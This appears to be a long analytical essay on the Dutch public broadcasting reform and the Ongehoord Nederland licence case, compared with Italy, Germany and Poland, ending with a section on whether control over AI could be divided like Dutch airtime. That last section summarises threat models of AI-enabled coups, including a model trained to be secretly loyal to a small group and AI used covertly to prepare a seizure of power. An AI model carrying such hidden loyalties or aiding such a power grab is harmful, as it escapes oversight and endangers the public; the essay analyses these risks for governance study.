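In 2015 the government proposed turning the NPO from a coordinating body into a directing one. The Council of State, which advises on all Dutch bills, described this change as an important part of the plan and advised the government not to send the bill to parliament before dealing with the Council's objections (Raad van State, 2015). The government revised the bill and its explanation, and a version became law in 2016.

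There was a reasonable case for giving the NPO more power. With three channels and many commercial rivals, somebody had to stop two associations from showing similar documentaries at the same hour. But the change also made the associations' independence depend a good deal on a central organisation that their members did not control.

### The mergers

Successive cabinets also wanted fewer broadcasters, and in the 2010s the associations merged under political and financial pressure. The Catholic KRO joined the orthodox Protestant NCRV, AVRO joined TROS, and VARA joined the youth broadcaster BNN. Smaller newcomers had to attach themselves to an established association: PowNed to AVROTROS, WNL to the older people's broadcaster Max, and the humanist broadcaster Human to the VPRO.

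The mergers made the legal basis of the system harder to defend. An association must still state in its statutes which social, cultural, religious or spiritual current it represents. In 1930 it was clear what the KRO represented, but KRO-NCRV combines two communities whose leaders once discouraged their followers from mixing, and it is hard to name a current in Dutch society that AVROTROS represents.

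### What the draft law would change

*Public broadcasters to be merged into four “houses” from 2029* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that a group now needs at least 50,000 paying members for a five-year provisional licence and 100,000 for a permanent place. The higher threshold is roughly one in 180 of the country's about 18 million people. Eleven associations currently hold a licence: AVROTROS, BNNVARA, the EO, Human, KRO-NCRV, Max, Ongehoord Nederland (ON), PowNed, the VPRO, WNL and Zwart.

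The draft law would replace the member-based broadcasters with four broadcasting houses. A single separate organisation, called NOS, would provide news, sport and education. It would be formed from the present NOS and the educational broadcaster NTR, neither of which has members. The houses would have a fixed place in the law, so broadcasters could no longer join the system or be expelled from it, though the regulator could still act against misconduct.

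Each house would be a foundation with one executive board and one supervisory board. Villamedia's *Publieke omroep gaat hervormen* (2026), an article on a Dutch journalism site, adds that directors and supervisors could serve at most two four-year terms. They would then have to wait two years before taking a similar post elsewhere in the system.

The existing associations could continue as clubs linked to a house, but they would no longer make programmes or employ the people who do. In her letter of 24 April 2026, *Toekomst mediabeleid* (Ministerie van OCW, 2026), media minister Rianne Letschert of the liberal party D66 called member associations a valuable way for a house to stay rooted in society. She also wanted alternatives, such as online communities, and a ban on holding posts in a house and a linked association at the same time.

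In September 2026 the draft was open for public consultation. It still had to go to the Council of State and then to both houses of parliament. As of April, Letschert planned to submit the bill in the first quarter of 2027, publish the law on 1 January 2028 and put it into effect a year later.

### The case against counting members

The plan comes from Letschert's predecessor, Eppo Bruins. He described six faults in the present system in a letter to parliament of 4 April 2025, *Toekomst mediabeleid* (Ministerie van OCW, 2025). Two of them directly concern the entry rule.

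The first reason is that nobody can tell which groups count as currents in society. Bruins argued that people's ties to communities had loosened and that they switched loyalties more quickly than before. The second reason is that repeated attempts to find measurable criteria for admitting new broadcasters had failed, which left the number of members as almost the only criterion in practice. A growing share of the population belongs to no broadcasting association, so Bruins doubted whether the associations together could still reflect the country.

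His remaining complaints were about how the system works. Assessments gave too much weight to variety compared with quality and reliability, responsibility was fragmented, the boards used up time and money, and the associations had too little say in the NPO's decisions. Membership contributed to some of this, because an association that could lose its place every five years had to promote its own brand. A good documentary on a shared channel helps the public broadcaster, but it brings in few members if viewers don't notice who made it.

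The evidence for his doubts about membership is fairly strong and older than he suggested. The 1974 trial election had already shown large gaps between the associations' membership and their support among voters.

Bruins also made an argument about political interference, which seems weaker. He thought it undesirable for the government to license broadcasters on the basis of their mission and identity, and argued that fixed places would end the role of politicians in deciding which voices get in. But counting members already reduces that role, because a minister who checks whether a group has 50,000 members doesn't have to judge whether its ideas deserve airtime. Under the new system, somebody must judge whether the houses together cover the views and needs of society well enough, and that is harder to do without taking sides. Fixed places do protect the houses from a hostile minister better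 than a licence that comes up for renewal, but they don't help groups that don't yet have a place.

The faults of the membership requirement did not make its abolition inevitable. The parliamentary motion that Bruins cited asked him to stop using membership as the *only* criterion, which he could also have done by adding others. Broadcasting elections, proposed earlier, would also have kept public support as the test. Bruins preferred to close the system. After a debate in April 2025, he concluded in Ministerie van OCW's *Toekomst mediabeleid* (2025) that parliament supported this, provided the system became more open to new voices.

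Money may have made the plan more attractive, since fewer boards would presumably cost less. The previous coalition planned to cut the public broadcaster's budget by €156.7 million a year from 2027, and the present cabinet has reversed only €45 million of that. Still, Letschert's main public argument is about competition from foreign platforms. In *Internetconsultatie wetsvoorstel hervorming landelijke publieke omroep* (Ministerie van OCW, 2026), her letter accompanying the draft bill, she argued that the public broadcaster could keep up with a changing society only if the system became simpler.

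### Who would share a house?

The draft does not fix which associations go together. They have already stated their preferences:

- KRO-NCRV, Max and WNL
- the EO, the VPRO and Human
- AVROTROS and PowNed
- BNNVARA and Zwart, a broadcaster set up by the rapper Akwasi to bring more diversity to television

Bruins wanted the houses to be roughly similar in size and each to cover a recognisable range of views. He considered four the minimum, because with fewer, each would have to serve so many groups that it would become "too grey". The second group on the list may not meet his test. It combines evangelical Christians with organised humanists and the VPRO, which no longer has ties to a church. They may work well together, since all three take questions of belief seriously, but they would share one board, one budget and one employer.

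The reform keeps external pluralism between the houses and introduces internal pluralism inside them. At present the EO's directors can decide to make a programme that the VPRO's directors would never make, as long as the NPO gives it money and a slot. In a joint house, the same directors would be responsible for both associations' programmes. Bruins wanted the public to be able to recognise the associations' separate voices in a house's programmes and wanted to hold the houses to account for this, but that protects an association's voice less than having its own organisation does.

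In return, the houses would gain some independence from the NPO, which would often fund whole themes or genres over several years instead of approving programmes one by one. If this works, an evangelical editor could have more freedom in 2029 than now, depending on how their house treats its minorities.

### Reactions from Hilversum and the regulator

The broadcasters have mostly accepted the plan, which gives them permanent places and frees them from rivals. After the broadcasters proposed a grouping, the NOS welcomed the survival of its name. The NTR was satisfied with much of its new task but regretted that it did not include culture, according to Villamedia's *Hervorming publieke omroep* (2026).

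The regulator, the Commissariaat, was more critical. It agreed that reform was necessary, but thought the draft gave the broadcasters too few clear rules and relied too heavily on self-regulation. It also thought the draft lacked concrete measures against the growing dominance of online platforms. Its chair, Amma Asante, pointed to two recent failures, the problems at ON and the workplace misconduct that a commission under Martin van Rijn found across the public broadcasters in 2024.

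The criticism is serious, even though a regulator can be expected to ask for more regulation. Under the present system, an association can lose its members or its licence, which is a crude sanction. The draft replaces both with reporting, evaluation and internal supervision. If a broadcasting house performs badly for ten years, the regulator can fine it, but neither viewers nor a minister can replace it.

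### Ongehoord Nederland

The case of ON ("Unheard Netherlands") shows what the existing rules can and cannot do. ON is a far-right broadcaster that recruited enough members for a provisional licence, started making programmes in 2022 and ran into trouble almost immediately. Letschert (2026) gave the following history of sanctions in answers to parliament dated 3 July 2026.

| Date | Body | Decision |
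|---|---|---|
| 2022 | NPO | Withheld 2.5% of ON's budget after the public broadcasters' ombudsman found breaches of their journalistic code |
| 2022 | NPO | Withheld another 1.5% because ON's conduct obstructed cooperation |
| 2023 | NPO | Withheld 3.5% after a second report by the ombudsman found that ON broke the code structurally |
| 2024 | NPO | Revoked the first two sanctions, to avoid the cost and effort of further proceedings |
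| 18 September 2025 | Commissariaat | Fined ON €40,000 for conflicts of interest and for breaking its own editorial statute |

In April 2023 the NPO asked the government to withdraw ON's licence, the first request of its kind. The state secretary for media refused because she saw too little legal basis. The NPO had treated breaches of the journalistic code as evidence that ON would not cooperate, but the code concerns the content of programmes, which was the Commissariaat's job to supervise. This careful reading of the law prevented the NPO from using a vague duty to cooperate to punish a broadcaster for what it aired.

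The 2025 fine concerned a director who had been responsible for personnel matters involving a relative, and a member of the editorial staff whose ties to a political party went beyond membership. Letschert explained that an association's outlook may resemble a party's, but that the association may not become the party's mouthpiece. The founders of the system would have found this distinction strange. In the 1950s the leader of the Labour Party in the lower house chaired VARA without the association being fined.

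In June 2026 another public association, PowNed, broadcast a documentary about the influence of the radical-right party Forum for Democracy on ON. Letschert said she had no information about any deals between the party and ON. Whether or not the allegations were true, the documentary was a good example of one independent broadcaster investigating another.

Meanwhile ON was becoming isolated. It was the only association without a place in the proposed houses. When an evaluation committee published a critical report on the public broadcasters, the NPO and every association except ON accepted its findings. ON complained that the committee had extended the period under review without a formal decision and considered a case in which ON's objection to the regulator was still pending. The other broadcasters then asked the NPO to request measures from the minister.

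### The Hitler clip and the minister's decision

In July 2026, ON posted a panel discussion on its YouTube channel that included part of a speech in which Hitler attacked a "rootless international clique", meaning the Jews. *Far-right broadcaster ON switched off over licensing breaches* (Darroch, 2026) reports that the panellists agreed that the "cosmopolitan elite" was "essentially hostile" to ordinary people, though they rejected Hitler's antisemitism. The panel included the editor-in-chief, Joost Niemöller, who later left.

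At the beginning of September, the Commissariaat wrote to Letschert asking her to withdraw ON's licence because it had concluded that ON was failing to meet its legal obligations. Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *Minister given permission to axe far-right TV broadcaster* that the letter described the show as a turning point. The NPO also asked her to intervene, saying that ON would not work with the other broadcasters.

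On 8 September Letschert announced that she intended to withdraw it. Her grounds were sanctions by the regulator, failure to meet the legal requirements, and the NPO's complaint about cooperation. She wrote in Ministerie van OCW's *Besluitvorming inzake aspirant-omroep Ongehoord Nederland* (2026) that she could not take such a step on her own and did not judge individual broadcasts, and that this was a good thing. ON could respond before she made a final decision.

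A majority in the lower house supported Minister Letschert on withdrawing the licence of Ongehoord Nederland (ON), according to Nieuws.nl's *Kamer steunt intrekken licentie Ongehoord Nederland (ON!)* (2026). The main argument for withdrawal is that public money comes with conditions, which ON had broken repeatedly over four years despite warnings and penalties. Hart van Nederland's *Minister Letschert over intrekken licentie ON!* (2026) summarises the regulator's findings on ON's spending of public money, its compliance with the law and its journalism. Supporters can also point out that the first request for withdrawal failed, and that the government had an opportunity in 2023 if it had simply wanted to remove a right-wing voice.

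After the decision to withdraw ON's licence, a representative of the broadcaster called it a "very worrying day" and promised to fight for the views of the right in general. *Gert Jan Mulder over ON!* (2026), an opinion piece on the right-wing site Dagelijksestandaard.nl, argued that a negative overall impression is not a legal ground for withdrawal. Nieuws.nl's *Rechtse partijen sceptisch over intrekken licentie ON!* (2026) reported on 24 September that several right-wing parties were sceptical about how the decision had been made.

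The critics have at least two good points. One is about the number of sanctions, because two sanctions by the regulator within five years are a ground for withdrawal. Darroch writes that the regulator fined ON twice in the past year, but Letschert's own account in July mentions a single decision, with a total fine of €40,000 for two kinds of breach. It also mentions an order to supply information, which carried a penalty that ON avoided by complying. Whether this adds up to two sanctions may matter if the case reaches court.

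It's also hard to separate the decision from the clip. Van Houwelingen (2026), a member of parliament for Forum for Democracy, asked in *Het voorgenomen besluit om de licentie van Ongehoord Nederland in te trekken* whether the broadcast had played a part, given that the minister had publicly called it "reprehensible" and "scandalous". Letschert has consistently based the withdrawal on the record as a whole. But in July, before the clip became a public issue, she was still weighing whether that record was enough, and by September the regulator was treating the show as a turning point. The breaches were real and mostly came before the show, but the show probably determined when the authorities acted on them.

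She also said that the regulator's verdict had left her no choice, according to Nieuws.nl's *Minister* (2026). That protects her against the charge of censorship, but it is hard to reconcile with her promise to consider ON's response carefully. Under Dutch law, a minister must withdraw a licence on some grounds and may do so on others, after considering whether a lighter measure would be enough. If she had no choice, ON could change the outcome only by showing in its response that the regulator was wrong.

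In *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Van Houwelingen over het voorgenomen besluit* of 2 November, Letschert (2026) still called the withdrawal a proposed decision and referred to the grounds she had given on 8 September.

ON has much better legal protection than the freethinkers had in 1936, when a minister ended their licence because of their aims. This time the minister needed a regulator's findings and grounds listed in a law, and ON can appeal. But ON got less support from other broadcasters than VARA did in 1934, when AVRO and the NCRV refused to take over VARA's hours. In 2026 the other broadcasters were among those asking for action against ON. They may have thought ON deserved it, while AVRO and the NCRV perhaps did not think VARA did. ON's fellow broadcasters also had an interest in the outcome, since they share a budget and a reputation with ON and would otherwise have had to find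 room for it in one of their houses.

The draft law would ease this last problem for them. In April Letschert still wanted the law to guarantee that every association with a licence, even a provisional one, could find a place in a house. Villamedia reports that under the September draft the minister can propose a grouping if the associations fail to agree, and that if this also fails, an association nobody wants can stay outside the system. ON could therefore disappear from the public broadcaster even if it won its licence case.

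### What a group loses when it can no longer recruit its way in

Seven of the eleven present associations entered by recruiting members after the system opened in 1965: the EO, Human, Max, ON, PowNed, WNL and Zwart. They did not need existing broadcasters to agree that evangelical Christians or older viewers, for example, lacked a voice. A group could show this itself by recruiting enough paying members.

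Under the draft law, a new group would have to persuade one of the houses to put it on the air. Bruins wanted to give the houses a legal duty to look for new voices, to offer people a way to report missing ones, and to make openness part of every assessment. His examples of how a house could stay in touch with the public included programme councils, audience panels and debates. These measures could work faster than recruiting members, since a house could put a new group on the air within months, while recruitment takes years and then produces a small broadcaster with little output.

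But a broadcasting house can also refuse, and then the group has nowhere else to go within the public system. The people who overlooked the group would also judge its complaint. In the 1960s, conservative Protestants complained that the NCRV no longer represented them. If the NCRV had had a legal duty to listen to everyone, it would probably have offered them a few programmes supervised by its own editors, but the EO's founders wanted to choose the editors themselves.

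The existing right to set up a broadcaster also affects groups that never use it. When Forum for Democracy asked the Commissariaat to take enforcement action, the regulator replied in part that the system allows people to set up their own broadcaster. From 2029 it could no longer give this useful answer to people who feel excluded. In this respect the new system would resemble the closed one of 1947 to 1965.

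The comparison has limits, because exclusion does a group much less harm now than it did then. In 1960, a group without airtime could hardly reach the country by radio. Today it can publish online for almost nothing, and ON posted its most notorious programme on YouTube, where it needed no licence. An excluded newcomer would still lose public money, a place on the main channels and the standing that comes with them.

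Existing members would also lose the only formal power that ordinary viewers have over the people who make their programmes. An association's members can in principle change its statutes or board at a general meeting, as the VPRO's did in 1968. The houses would be foundations, like the early KRO, with no members who could outvote the directors. Few people attend general meetings, though, and most members probably joined without ever intending to.

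## Does dividing airtime prevent capture better than other designs?

Dividing public broadcasting among separate organisations slows down a government that wants to take control, but a single broadcaster can be about as safe if politicians don't choose the people who run it. Germany puts each of its public broadcasters under a council drawn largely from social groups. Germany scores slightly better than the Netherlands on political independence in the Media Pluralism Monitor 2026, a comparison of European media systems. Italy divided its public broadcaster among political parties and scores much worse. In Poland, a new parliamentary majority took over public television in under two weeks.

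### Italy: a channel for each party

Until the mid-1970s the Italian government controlled RAI, the national public broadcaster, and the Christian Democrats led every government. The Constitutional Court objected to this control in 1974, and a 1975 law moved oversight from the cabinet to parliament. The parties then divided RAI among themselves. The first television channel stayed with the Christian Democrats, the second went to the Socialists and, from the late 1980s, the third went to the Communists. Italians call the practice *lottizzazione*, after the division of land into plots. Researchers at the University of Perugia trace it to clientelism, lasting networks in which powerful people hand out resources in return for votes and support.

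At Italy's RAI, Catholics and communists each had a channel whose editors shared their outlook, so to a viewer it looked a little like the Dutch system. But the channels all belonged to one company, and the parties in parliament chose most of its board, so a party's share of RAI depended on its current strength in parliament. In the Netherlands, by contrast, VARA's directors answered to the association even when the Labour Party was in opposition.

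A 2015 law gave RAI, Italy's public broadcaster, a board of seven. Each house of parliament elects two members, the government picks two and the staff elect one. A coalition with a majority in both houses can normally count on four of the seven seats, one from each house plus the government's two.

The opposition has one real veto, because RAI's president needs the support of two-thirds of a parliamentary oversight committee. A veto like this protects a broadcaster only if deadlock hurts the government at least as much as the opposition. The president's post has been vacant since 2024, according to *Italy 2026*, a country report by the Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom, the research institute in Florence that runs the Monitor. The most senior board member carries out the president's duties, according to the European Commission's rule-of-law report of July 2026, so RAI keeps running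 under a board on which the government has a majority. OBCT, a research centre in Trento, reports that the governing side also boycotted the oversight committee for two years, until the committee's members resigned en masse in July 2026.

Households pay for RAI through their electricity bills. The government lowered the fee from €90 to €70 for 2024 and made up most of the difference from the state budget, then raised the fee again. It also cut RAI's public funding by €10 million for 2026, describing the cut as a way to rationalise costs. Neither change was ruinous, but both made it clear to RAI's managers that the government decides how much money RAI gets.

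The press freedom consortium MFRR (2026) lists sustained political interference in RAI among Italy's recurring problems. It recorded 263 alerts in Italy in about two years, but these cover all media and include physical attacks and lawsuits, so the total doesn't measure interference in RAI.

### Germany: a council with a limit on politicians

German public television consists mainly of ARD, a network of regional broadcasters, and ZDF, a national broadcaster based on a treaty between the federal states, now sixteen. Churches, trade unions, employers, sports federations and other groups send members to the councils that supervise the broadcasters. Some councils also include members of governments and parliaments, but according to *The political system and its impact on the media landscape in Germany*, these are not in the majority. Under this system, called internal pluralism, a Catholic and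 a trade unionist who would each have had their own broadcaster in the Netherlands sit on the same council and have to agree on a director.

The design nearly failed in 2009, when conservative politicians on ZDF's administrative council blocked a new contract for the editor-in-chief, Nikolaus Brender, against the director-general's wishes. Two state governments then challenged ZDF's rules before the Constitutional Court. On 25 March 2014 the Court ruled that people close to the state could hold at most a third of the seats on ZDF's supervisory bodies. They had held about 44% of the television council, the larger of the two. One judge, Andreas Paulus, wanted the councils largely free of state representatives.

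The television council now has 60 members, so at most 20 can be close to the state. Electing a director-general takes 36 votes, so even if all 20 backed the same candidate, they would need 16 of the other 40 members. Blocking a candidate takes only 25 members, so the 20 would need just five allies. The parties also have more influence than this limit suggests, because many of the other members have party sympathies, and council members have long met in informal conservative and left-leaning circles before important votes.

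A majority in one parliament can't rewrite ZDF's rules, because all sixteen states must agree to change the treaty. The same requirement makes ZDF's income vulnerable. An independent commission, the KEF, calculates how much money the public broadcasters need, but every state has to approve an increase in the household fee. *Germany 2026*, also from the Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom, describes a crisis after several states blocked the KEF's recommended rise to €18.94 a month. In 2021, the Constitutional Court put an earlier increase into effect after Saxony-Anhalt alone had blocked it.

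A hostile German state government can therefore delay the broadcasters' funding, but this does not let it appoint their editors. To appoint them, it would need many allies on the councils, and a court that has already intervened against political influence would have to allow it.

### Poland: a new law, then a shareholder's decision

In October 2015 the nationalist-conservative party Law and Justice and its allies won a majority of seats in the lower house of Poland's parliament. At the time, the broadcasting regulator, KRRiT, appointed the boards of the public television company TVP. On 30 December the lower house passed a law that ended the board members' terms and let the treasury minister choose new ones. The president, who was from the same party, signed it on 7 January 2016. The next day the minister put Jacek Kurski, a Law and Justice politician, in charge of TVP.

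Later that year, parliament created a National Media Council, which, according to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, was responsible for appointing and dismissing the boards of the public media companies. The lower house elected three of its five members. In December 2016 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that excluding the regulator from these appointments was unconstitutional, but the governing majority left the new council in place. Having a regulator, a constitution and a favourable ruling was therefore not enough to restore the old system. According to Free Press Unlimited's *Press freedom*, TVP became a mouthpiece for government propaganda.

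Donald Tusk's coalition took office in December 2023 and faced a different obstacle, because the president could veto any new media law. Its culture minister used company law instead. On 19 December he dismissed the boards of TVP, Polish Radio and the press agency PAP, acting on behalf of the state as their sole shareholder. The president then vetoed money for public media, and within days the minister put all three companies into liquidation.

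Poland's public media companies were still in liquidation in July 2026, under liquidators whom the minister appoints directly, according to the European Commission's report on Poland. The regulator had withheld licence-fee money from them until courts ruled that this was a serious violation of the law. The Commission reports that public media content has become less biased and polarising in the past two years, but it cites the Monitor's finding that political coverage in news programmes has become more polarised, especially around elections.

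Tusk's government had a much better justification than its predecessor because it was undoing a takeover. But it also gained control by replacing the managers, and a future government could do the same without passing a law. A draft media law from December 2025 would return appointments to the regulator and abolish the National Media Council. *Poland 2026*, from the Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom, predicts that the law would bring only minimal improvements for public media.

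A Dutch-style division would probably have slowed both Polish governments. In 2015, the majority would have had to remove the directors of several private associations, each of which could have gone to court over its property and staff. The method used in 2023 wouldn't have worked, because the state owns no shares in an association. But the 2015 majority could still have repealed the associations' right to airtime and given their money to a new state company.

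### The same questions for the Netherlands

The table sets out the present arrangements. Germany's row describes ZDF, since ARD's broadcasters each have their own rules.

| | Who appoints the managers | Who pays | Who owns the equipment | What a simple majority can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | A board of seven, on which the governing coalition can normally get four seats | Households, through a fee, plus advertising | RAI, which also controls a listed transmitter company | The fee, the budget and the rules for choosing the board |
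| Germany | A council in which people close to the state have at most a third of the seats | Households, through a fee that all sixteen states must approve | ZDF has its own studios and rents transmitters | Very little in any one state, except to block a higher fee |
| Poland | Liquidators, whom the culture minister appoints | Households, through a fee, plus the state budget and advertising | State-owned companies have the studios, a private company the transmitters | Almost everything, if the president agrees |
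| Netherlands | Each association chooses its own; the government appoints the NPO's supervisory board | Taxpayers, plus advertising | Broadcasters and contractors have the studios, private companies the transmitters | The budget, the licensing rules and the whole Media Act |

The Dutch design is strongest against capture through appointments, because no minister or parliamentary majority can dismiss the director of the VPRO or the EO. Equipment also matters less than it did in 1940, when one studio and one transmitter were enough to control Dutch radio. The state has sold the transmitter business it once held through Nozema, and most viewers now get television by cable or internet.

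The Dutch system gives much weaker protection against pressure through law and money. The previous coalition could plan a large budget cut without taking over any association. The draft law of September 2026 would take programme-making away from all the associations, and an ordinary vote in both houses is enough to pass it. The minister also has a say in which channels exist. On 30 April 2026 she approved closing NPO 2 extra and BVN, a channel for Dutch speakers abroad, at the end of the year, according to State Media Monitor's *Nederlandse Publieke Omroep (NPO)*.

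The NPO weakens the argument that there is no single body to capture. A government that gained control of the NPO's schedule and budget could drop programmes it disliked while leaving all eleven associations independent. In the 1970s, a government would have had to deal with each large association separately, because each had its own airtime.

### What the Media Pluralism Monitor measures

The Monitor estimates risks to media pluralism as percentages, so a lower score is better. The 2026 results for the four countries are:

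| Country | Overall risk | Risk to political independence |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 30% | 17% |
| Netherlands | 34% | 19% |
| Italy | 51% | 48% |
| Poland | 52% | 53% |

The EU average for overall risk is 49%, and Sweden does best at 26%, according to the news agency Lusa's *Portugal* (2026).

For each country, national experts answer about 200 questions, which the researchers combine into 20 indicators and four broad areas. One question in *Questionnaire MPM2026*, from the Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom, is whether the rules against media concentration also apply to digital media. "Yes" counts as low risk, "only for some" as medium and "no" as high. Other questions require a number. For example, the risk is high if the four largest owners have over 60% of the television market.

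Political independence is one of the four areas. *Politics vs. press*, the Centre's introduction to this area, describes five indicators: political control of media companies, editorial autonomy, political information during elections, state money for the media, and the independence of public service media. The last matters most for comparing the four designs. The European Commission reports a high risk to public service media's independence in Italy and Poland, unchanged from 2025.

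*The Netherlands 2026* and the German summary give only the score for the whole area, not the score for public media. If the five indicators count equally, a country with 5% on four of them and 75% on public media would average 19%, the same as the Dutch score. Such a split is unlikely in the Netherlands, because the Centre finds broad agreement that politicians have little to no influence on media outlets or their content. But it adds that no law guarantees this, and warns that the planned reforms and budget cuts could put editorial independence under more pressure.

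The two-point gap between Germany and the Netherlands is too small to show that councils work better than associations. The 29-point gap between the Netherlands and Italy is more informative, since both countries divided public broadcasting along political or religious lines. It suggests that division alone isn't enough to prevent capture, though much of the gap may come from things other than RAI, such as politicians who own newspapers.

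### The division or the country?

The scores can't isolate the effect of the associations, because the Netherlands differs from Poland in many other ways that also protect its media. In their Dutch report for the Euromedia Ownership Monitor, Vandenberghe and d’Haenens (2025) describe the country as a mature parliamentary democracy with a well-developed welfare state that scores 97 out of 100 for political rights and civil liberties. Such a country might score about 19% with any reasonable broadcasting system. Sweden has the lowest overall risk in the EU and never divided its airtime among religious and political associations.

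The ideal comparison would be with a Netherlands that had a single national broadcaster but was otherwise the same. Plans for one failed in the 1920s and again after the war, so that comparison isn't available. Divided airtime and low political interference may also have a common cause. A country where no group can govern alone tends to get coalition cabinets, and it may also tend to divide its radio airtime. If coalitions interfere less, low interference would go together with divided airtime even if dividing it had no effect.

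Another limitation is that the Monitor's indicator on public media assesses whether the rules on management and funding keep governments out. A country with good rules gets a lower risk score partly because it has those rules, so the score isn't independent evidence that they work.

Other rankings can change for reasons unrelated to how public broadcasting is organised. In the World Press Freedom Index, the Netherlands ranked 28th in 2022 and third in 2025, according to DutchNews.nl's *World press freedom index shows worst point in 25-year history* (2026). The basic design of its public broadcaster hardly changed in those three years. The low ranking followed the murder of the crime reporter Peter R. de Vries in Amsterdam in July 2021.

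*Netherlands*, a country profile from the University of Perugia, mostly credits politics with preventing capture. It argues that coalition government limited the power of the executive, and that today's fragmented parliament, in which the cabinet lacks a majority, still prevents any single party from gaining lasting control over key institutions. On this view, a Dutch prime minister who wanted a Polish-style media law would fail because no coalition partner would vote for it, not because there are eleven associations. The profile also gives pillarisation some credit for a strong culture of editorial autonomy, and doesn't treat the two explanations as rivals.

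Dutch history only partly supports the political explanation. The associations lasted less than a year after the Germans removed parliament and the cabinet in 1940, which suggests that they had depended on both. But coalition government did not protect VARA in the 1930s. The religious parties that governed together also dominated the commission that censored it. Coalitions seem to protect mainly their own members, and the socialists did not enter the cabinet until 1939.

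Italy also counts against the political explanation. It too is a rich democracy with coalition governments and an independent constitutional court, yet RAI remains at high risk. Germany has similar advantages but doesn't let the governing parties fill most of the seats on the bodies that choose who runs a broadcaster. Evidence from only four countries is weak, but who appoints the managers seems to matter more than the number of broadcasters. Dutch associations and German councils both keep most of these appointments out of the government's control.

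Dutch broadcasters get less protection from the courts than German broadcasters do. Since 1983 the Dutch constitution has banned advance supervision of broadcast content, so a new Control Commission would be unconstitutional. But Dutch judges may not strike down an act of parliament for violating the constitution, although they can set it aside if it conflicts with a human rights treaty or EU law. This makes the European Media Freedom Act especially useful in the Netherlands. Since 8 August 2025, Article 5 of the Act has required member states to respect the editorial and operational independence of public media (Reporters Without Borders [RSF], 2025). Italy is bound by the same rule but has so far left the governance of its public broadcaster, RAI, unchanged, so it is unclear how much Article 5 would achieve against an unwilling government.

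Coalition politics is probably the main reason no recent Dutch government has tried to take over public broadcasting. The associations would matter more if one did try, because that government would have to change the law, cut off funding or gain control of the NPO, and each would take time and attract attention. From 2029, the planned merger into four houses could offer a rough test of how much the separate associations contribute. But budget cuts are due in 2027, so it will be hard to tell which change caused any rise in the Dutch risk score.

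## Could control over AI be divided among associations in the same way?

Associations could share control over AI, but dividing it the way the Dutch divided radio would probably not be enough. An organisation that makes better use of its computing power can use its lead to get more, whereas a broadcasting association could not use its airtime to take anyone else's. A safer arrangement would be a shared model whose most dangerous uses require the consent of several associations, which would give them a veto that the Dutch associations never had.

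### When nobody else has to cooperate

People who try to seize power illegally usually need a lot of help, and enough refusals can stop them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove the need for that help. If AI did the work of soldiers and civil servants and obeyed whoever controlled it, a small group could rule without anyone else's cooperation. That group might be a government or the leaders of an AI company, who could train a model to be secretly loyal to them and then sell the model to the army.

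The need for people's cooperation was already a weak protection on Dutch radio in 1940. The Germans needed only one willing reporter to cover an NSB march that the associations refused to report on. But they had to find him, and they still needed technicians, announcers and musicians to keep the station running, whereas with obedient AI they would have needed almost nobody.

The argument depends on two conditions that may not be met. AI would have to be able to replace most of the people a government relies on, including those who do physical work. The small group would also need much better AI than its opponents, or at least control over the AI that the army and the ministries use. If several rival groups had equally good AI, each could use it to resist the others, which is the main reason to consider dividing control over AI.

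### Who writes the rules now

For now, the companies that train the leading models also write the rules for them. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) describes the Model Spec as a public account of how the company wants its models to behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and trains the models to respect its limits, developers direct their own applications within those limits, and users direct the model within what is left. The blogger Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that the Spec is still the only source of instructions at the highest level.

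OpenAI has said it does not want a few people to control AI. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it wants AI that more people can understand and help shape, but helping to shape a document gives people much less control than a vote on it would.

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the equivalent document for its Claude models, Anthropic says it wants Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that people seizing power have always needed, and to refuse to help them, even if Anthropic asks. Helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is one of seven things Claude must never do, whatever its instructions.

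If this worked, the plotters would again face the old obstacle of depending on workers who might refuse. But Anthropic trains the refusal into the model and could presumably train it out. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, points out that the constitution does not address who is in charge of changing it or who has to approve a change. An essay in Lawfare asks where the authority to call such a document a constitution comes from. The Dutch government could tighten the radio rules by decree in 1933, and a company can probably revise its own rules even more easily.

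No single company controls AI. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, describe a small group of private companies competing to develop highly capable general-purpose models. Control is divided in a sense, but the arrangement looks more like the 1920s market in rented airtime than the airtime decree, because no company is guaranteed a share.

### Matching the parts

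A quick web search found nobody who has applied the Dutch broadcasting model to AI. Verhulst (2023) comes fairly close in *Steering Responsible AI*, which starts from media policy, where governments have long tried to stop one owner from dominating. He argues for "algorithmic pluralism", in which people choose among algorithms that reflect different values. He thinks no AI system can be neutral, because its designers have their own views and its training data contain biases. Lambertus Perquin, who led the KRO, objected to AVRO's neutrality on rather similar grounds.

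One of Verhulst's examples is the social network Bluesky, where users can switch between feeds made by different developers. He admits that many people may never change the default feed, or may choose feeds that confirm their existing views. But his proposal mainly concerns what people see, and a choice of feeds would do little against a group that used AI to run an army.

*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) uses the same term for a situation in which no set of algorithms severely limits people's access to opportunity. If every large employer screened applicants with the same program, for example, a person it wrongly rejected would be rejected by all of them. Avoiding this is also a reason to want several systems, but it is a different reason from preventing a coup.

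For the question of who holds power, the Dutch system and AI compare roughly as follows.

| Dutch radio | Nearest equivalent in AI | Where the comparison breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Transmitter | Computing hardware | International agreements left the Netherlands two transmitters, but anyone with enough money can build another data centre |
| Airtime | A share of the computing | An hour was equally long for everyone, but better software gets more out of the same computer |
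| Broadcasting association | The body that instructs a model | Anyone with a radio could hear what VARA broadcast, but the public sees very little of what an AI system does |
| Control Commission | The regulator | The commission could ask for a script in advance, but a model writes something new for every request |

Associations would find it harder to monitor each other's use of AI than each other's broadcasts. A radio programme has no effect unless people hear it, so the other associations could hear what VARA was doing with its airtime. An AI system can write software or move money without anyone outside the association noticing. An association could use its share of the computing power to prepare a coup while its rivals assumed it was answering members' questions.

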